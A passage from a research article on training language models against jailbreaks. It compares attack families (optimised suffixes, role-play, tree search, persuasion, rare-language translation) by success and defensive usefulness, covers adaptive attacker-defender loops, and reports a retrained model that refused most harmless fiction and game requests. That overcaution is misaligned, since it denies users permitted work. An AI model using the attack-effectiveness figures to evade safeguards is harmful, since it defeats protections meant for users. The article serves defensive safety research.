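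φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set that leaves out i. This is the average improvement from adding attack i when the attacks join the defence in random order.

Suppose two attacks expose much the same weakness, an overlap that success rates wouldn't show. Each raises the safety score by 0.6 alone, but together they raise it by only 0.7. Whichever is added first contributes 0.6 and the other contributes 0.1, so averaging over both orders gives each a value of 0.35.

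An exact calculation for ten attacks needs a safety score for each of the 1,024 possible sets. Zhou and colleagues instead trained a small model on the scores from a sample of sets and used it to predict the others. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on different sets of attacks, a small model trained on 150 measured sets explained about 83% of the variation in safety scores among held-out sets.

One experiment tested ten kinds of attack, one at a time, on Llama-3-8B to find out whether the attacks that succeed are also the ones most useful to a defence. The defence placed examples of the attack in the model's prompt without changing its parameters. The rank correlation between success and usefulness was only 0.215. Optimised suffixes, which are strings of tokens added to a request, succeeded most often, at 62%, but came seventh in usefulness. Role-play came second in usefulness but never succeeded,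 so a developer who collected only successful attacks would have left it out.

The evidence for a weak relationship is limited. Role-play scored 0.890 and optimised suffixes 0.846, so small differences decide the ranking. With only ten kinds of attack, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7.

Zhou and colleagues also compared sets of attacks on Ministral-3-8B, using a score that penalised needless refusals. The two most successful attacks scored 0.57, slightly worse than the average of 0.62 for five random pairs. A search that repeatedly added whichever attack helped most found a pair that scored 0.85. The four most successful attacks scored 0.86, and the four found by the search scored 0.94. Choosing by success was therefore much less of a disadvantage with four attacks than with two. This test also put examples in the prompt, so the best choices for training might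 differ.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

Fable 5 and its update, Fable 5.1, are a natural comparison because both faced the same kinds of attack. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco describes child safety as the most serious weakness found in the first round of testing. The table gives the attack success rates for child safety requests and for all requests.

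| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety, tree search | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Child safety, one-shot persuasion | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| Child safety, both attacks combined | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| All requests, tree search | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| All requests, one-shot persuasion | 0.4% | 7.6% |

Franco reads the fall under tree search as evidence that targeted retraining works, and the rise under persuasion as a warning that a fix for one kind of attack may not carry over to another. The combined child-safety rate supports the warning. Successful attacks fell by 35 under tree search and rose by 33 under persuasion, so the total hardly changed.

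It is less clear whether the comparison is evidence about training on early successes. Anthropic hasn't published the training changes, so nobody outside the company knows whether it used prompts like these. If it had trained Fable 5.1 to resist tree search in general, the attack's success rate should have fallen across many topics. The rate fell only for child safety, stayed level for privacy and rose for the other eight categories. That pattern looks more like the result of extra training on child safety than of training against tree search.

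Some of the protection may have carried over to persuasion. The rate for child safety is 4.6%, which is lower than the 7.6% rate for all requests and might have been higher without the update.

The safeguards and the attacking model changed along with the model's training. Anthropic says it adjusted Fable 5.1's safeguards to block fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's did at launch, which may have let more attack prompts reach the model. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which could also account for some of the rise under persuasion.

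### Learning the style of an attack

A model trained on successful attacks may learn to recognise their style without getting better at recognising harm. *AutoRed* (2025) found large safety gains on test prompts written in a similar style to its training prompts, and attributed them to that similarity.

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training two copies of Llama-3.1-8B in the same way on different attacks. One copy learned from successful single-line refinement prompts, and the other from prompts by an attacking model that had received no examples of jailbreaks and had to invent its own. The table gives average harm scores from 0 to 1 across two sets of requests.

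| Attack | Original model | Trained on refinement prompts | Trained on invented prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-line refinement | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Tree search | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Automatically generated disguises | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| One-shot persuasion | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation into rarer languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Training on refinement prompts worked very well against refinement but barely helped against persuasion. It didn't help much against tree search either, even though tree search also rewrites prompts in response to the model's replies. Training on the invented prompts gave broader protection, which suggests that the problem is narrow training data rather than training on attacks in general.

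Some methods avoid the problem even with narrow training data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. When trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, the method rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, about the same as training it on three kinds of attack. This shows that protection can extend well beyond the style of the training prompts, although the method differs from ordinary refusal training.

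### Attackers who change their approach

Attackers can also respond to new training by changing their prompts. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how quickly a defender can keep up. They took one successful example of each of several attack strategies, had a language model write about a thousand variations on each strategy, and trained a classifier to block similar prompts. The classifier cut the attacks' success rate more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on altered versions, such as a different cipher. The altered versions kept the basic strategy, and the protection came from a filter in front of the model, so the result doesn't show that refusal training would generalise as well.

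Repeating the cycle doesn't guarantee that the defender keeps up. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model and a small defending model against each other for twelve rounds. After each round, the defender learned to refuse up to 64 of the attacks that had worked. But the attacker's median success rate against the current defender still rose from about 4% in its first few updates to 40% in its last few.

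Meanwhile, the attacks became more alike. Tava found that the average distance between different attacks on the same request fell to 61–63% of its original value. An attacker rewarded only for success converges on the attacks that work, so the defender trains against a shrinking range of them. The twelve defender updates were small, and larger ones might have worked better.

Repeated training in *CHASE* gave more encouraging results. The average harm score on the five attacks left out of training fell by 43% after one round and 76% after three. The share of requests on which the attacking model got past refusals rose from 51% to 76% over the rounds, but the answers it obtained became less convincing and less specific. The average harm score of its attacks fell from 0.47 to 0.22.

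### Refusing harmless fiction

The model that learned from invented prompts refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it answered only 44% of 250 harmless requests designed to look dangerous. It answered 8% of harmless questions set in games or stories. Its score on a general test of conversation also fell, from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

Many jailbreaks use fiction, and the model evidently learned to treat fiction as a warning sign. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that this may be acceptable because it blocks so many attacks, though novelists would probably disagree. The harmless examples in training were everyday instructions, which did little to teach the model to distinguish harmful stories from innocent ones. Adding harmless requests in the same styles as the attacks might help, but the researchers didn't test this.

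Shen and colleagues report that their training preserved performance in mathematics and science, but they give no results on harmless requests that resemble attacks.

### Holding out whole families of attack

Once a developer trains on early successes, the timing of the first success is no longer a fair test of how deep the model's safety training is. After the easy requests in the uneven model are fixed, the share of successes within ten attempts that come on the first attempt falls from 36% to about 10%. Someone who took early success as a sign of shallow training would conclude that training had become deeper across all requests, even though four fifths of them were as easy to break as before.

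The remedy is to keep some attack families out of training and use them only for testing. Holding back individual prompts isn't enough. The copy of Llama trained on refinement prompts would have looked very safe on new refinement prompts. Only tests on other families showed how little it had learned about them.

It can be hard to decide what counts as a separate family of attacks. Shen and colleagues describe tree search and refinement as unseen attacks, but both can produce role-play and hypothetical scenarios, which were among the 17 disguises in the training data. Their gradient-based attack is a better test of how the model handles unfamiliar prompts, because its token strings look nothing like those disguises. The test would be stronger still if the researchers had generated new strings against the trained model, since strings made for one version of a model may stop working on another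 for reasons unrelated to safety.

A fair test would therefore run the held-out attacks from scratch on both the original and retrained models, with the same attacker and the same requests. It would continue for many attempts, because an improvement on the first attempt may largely disappear by the hundredth. It would also include harmless requests written in the style of the attacks. Even held-out attack families eventually become less useful as a test, because a developer who repeatedly picks the model that does best against them is indirectly training on them.
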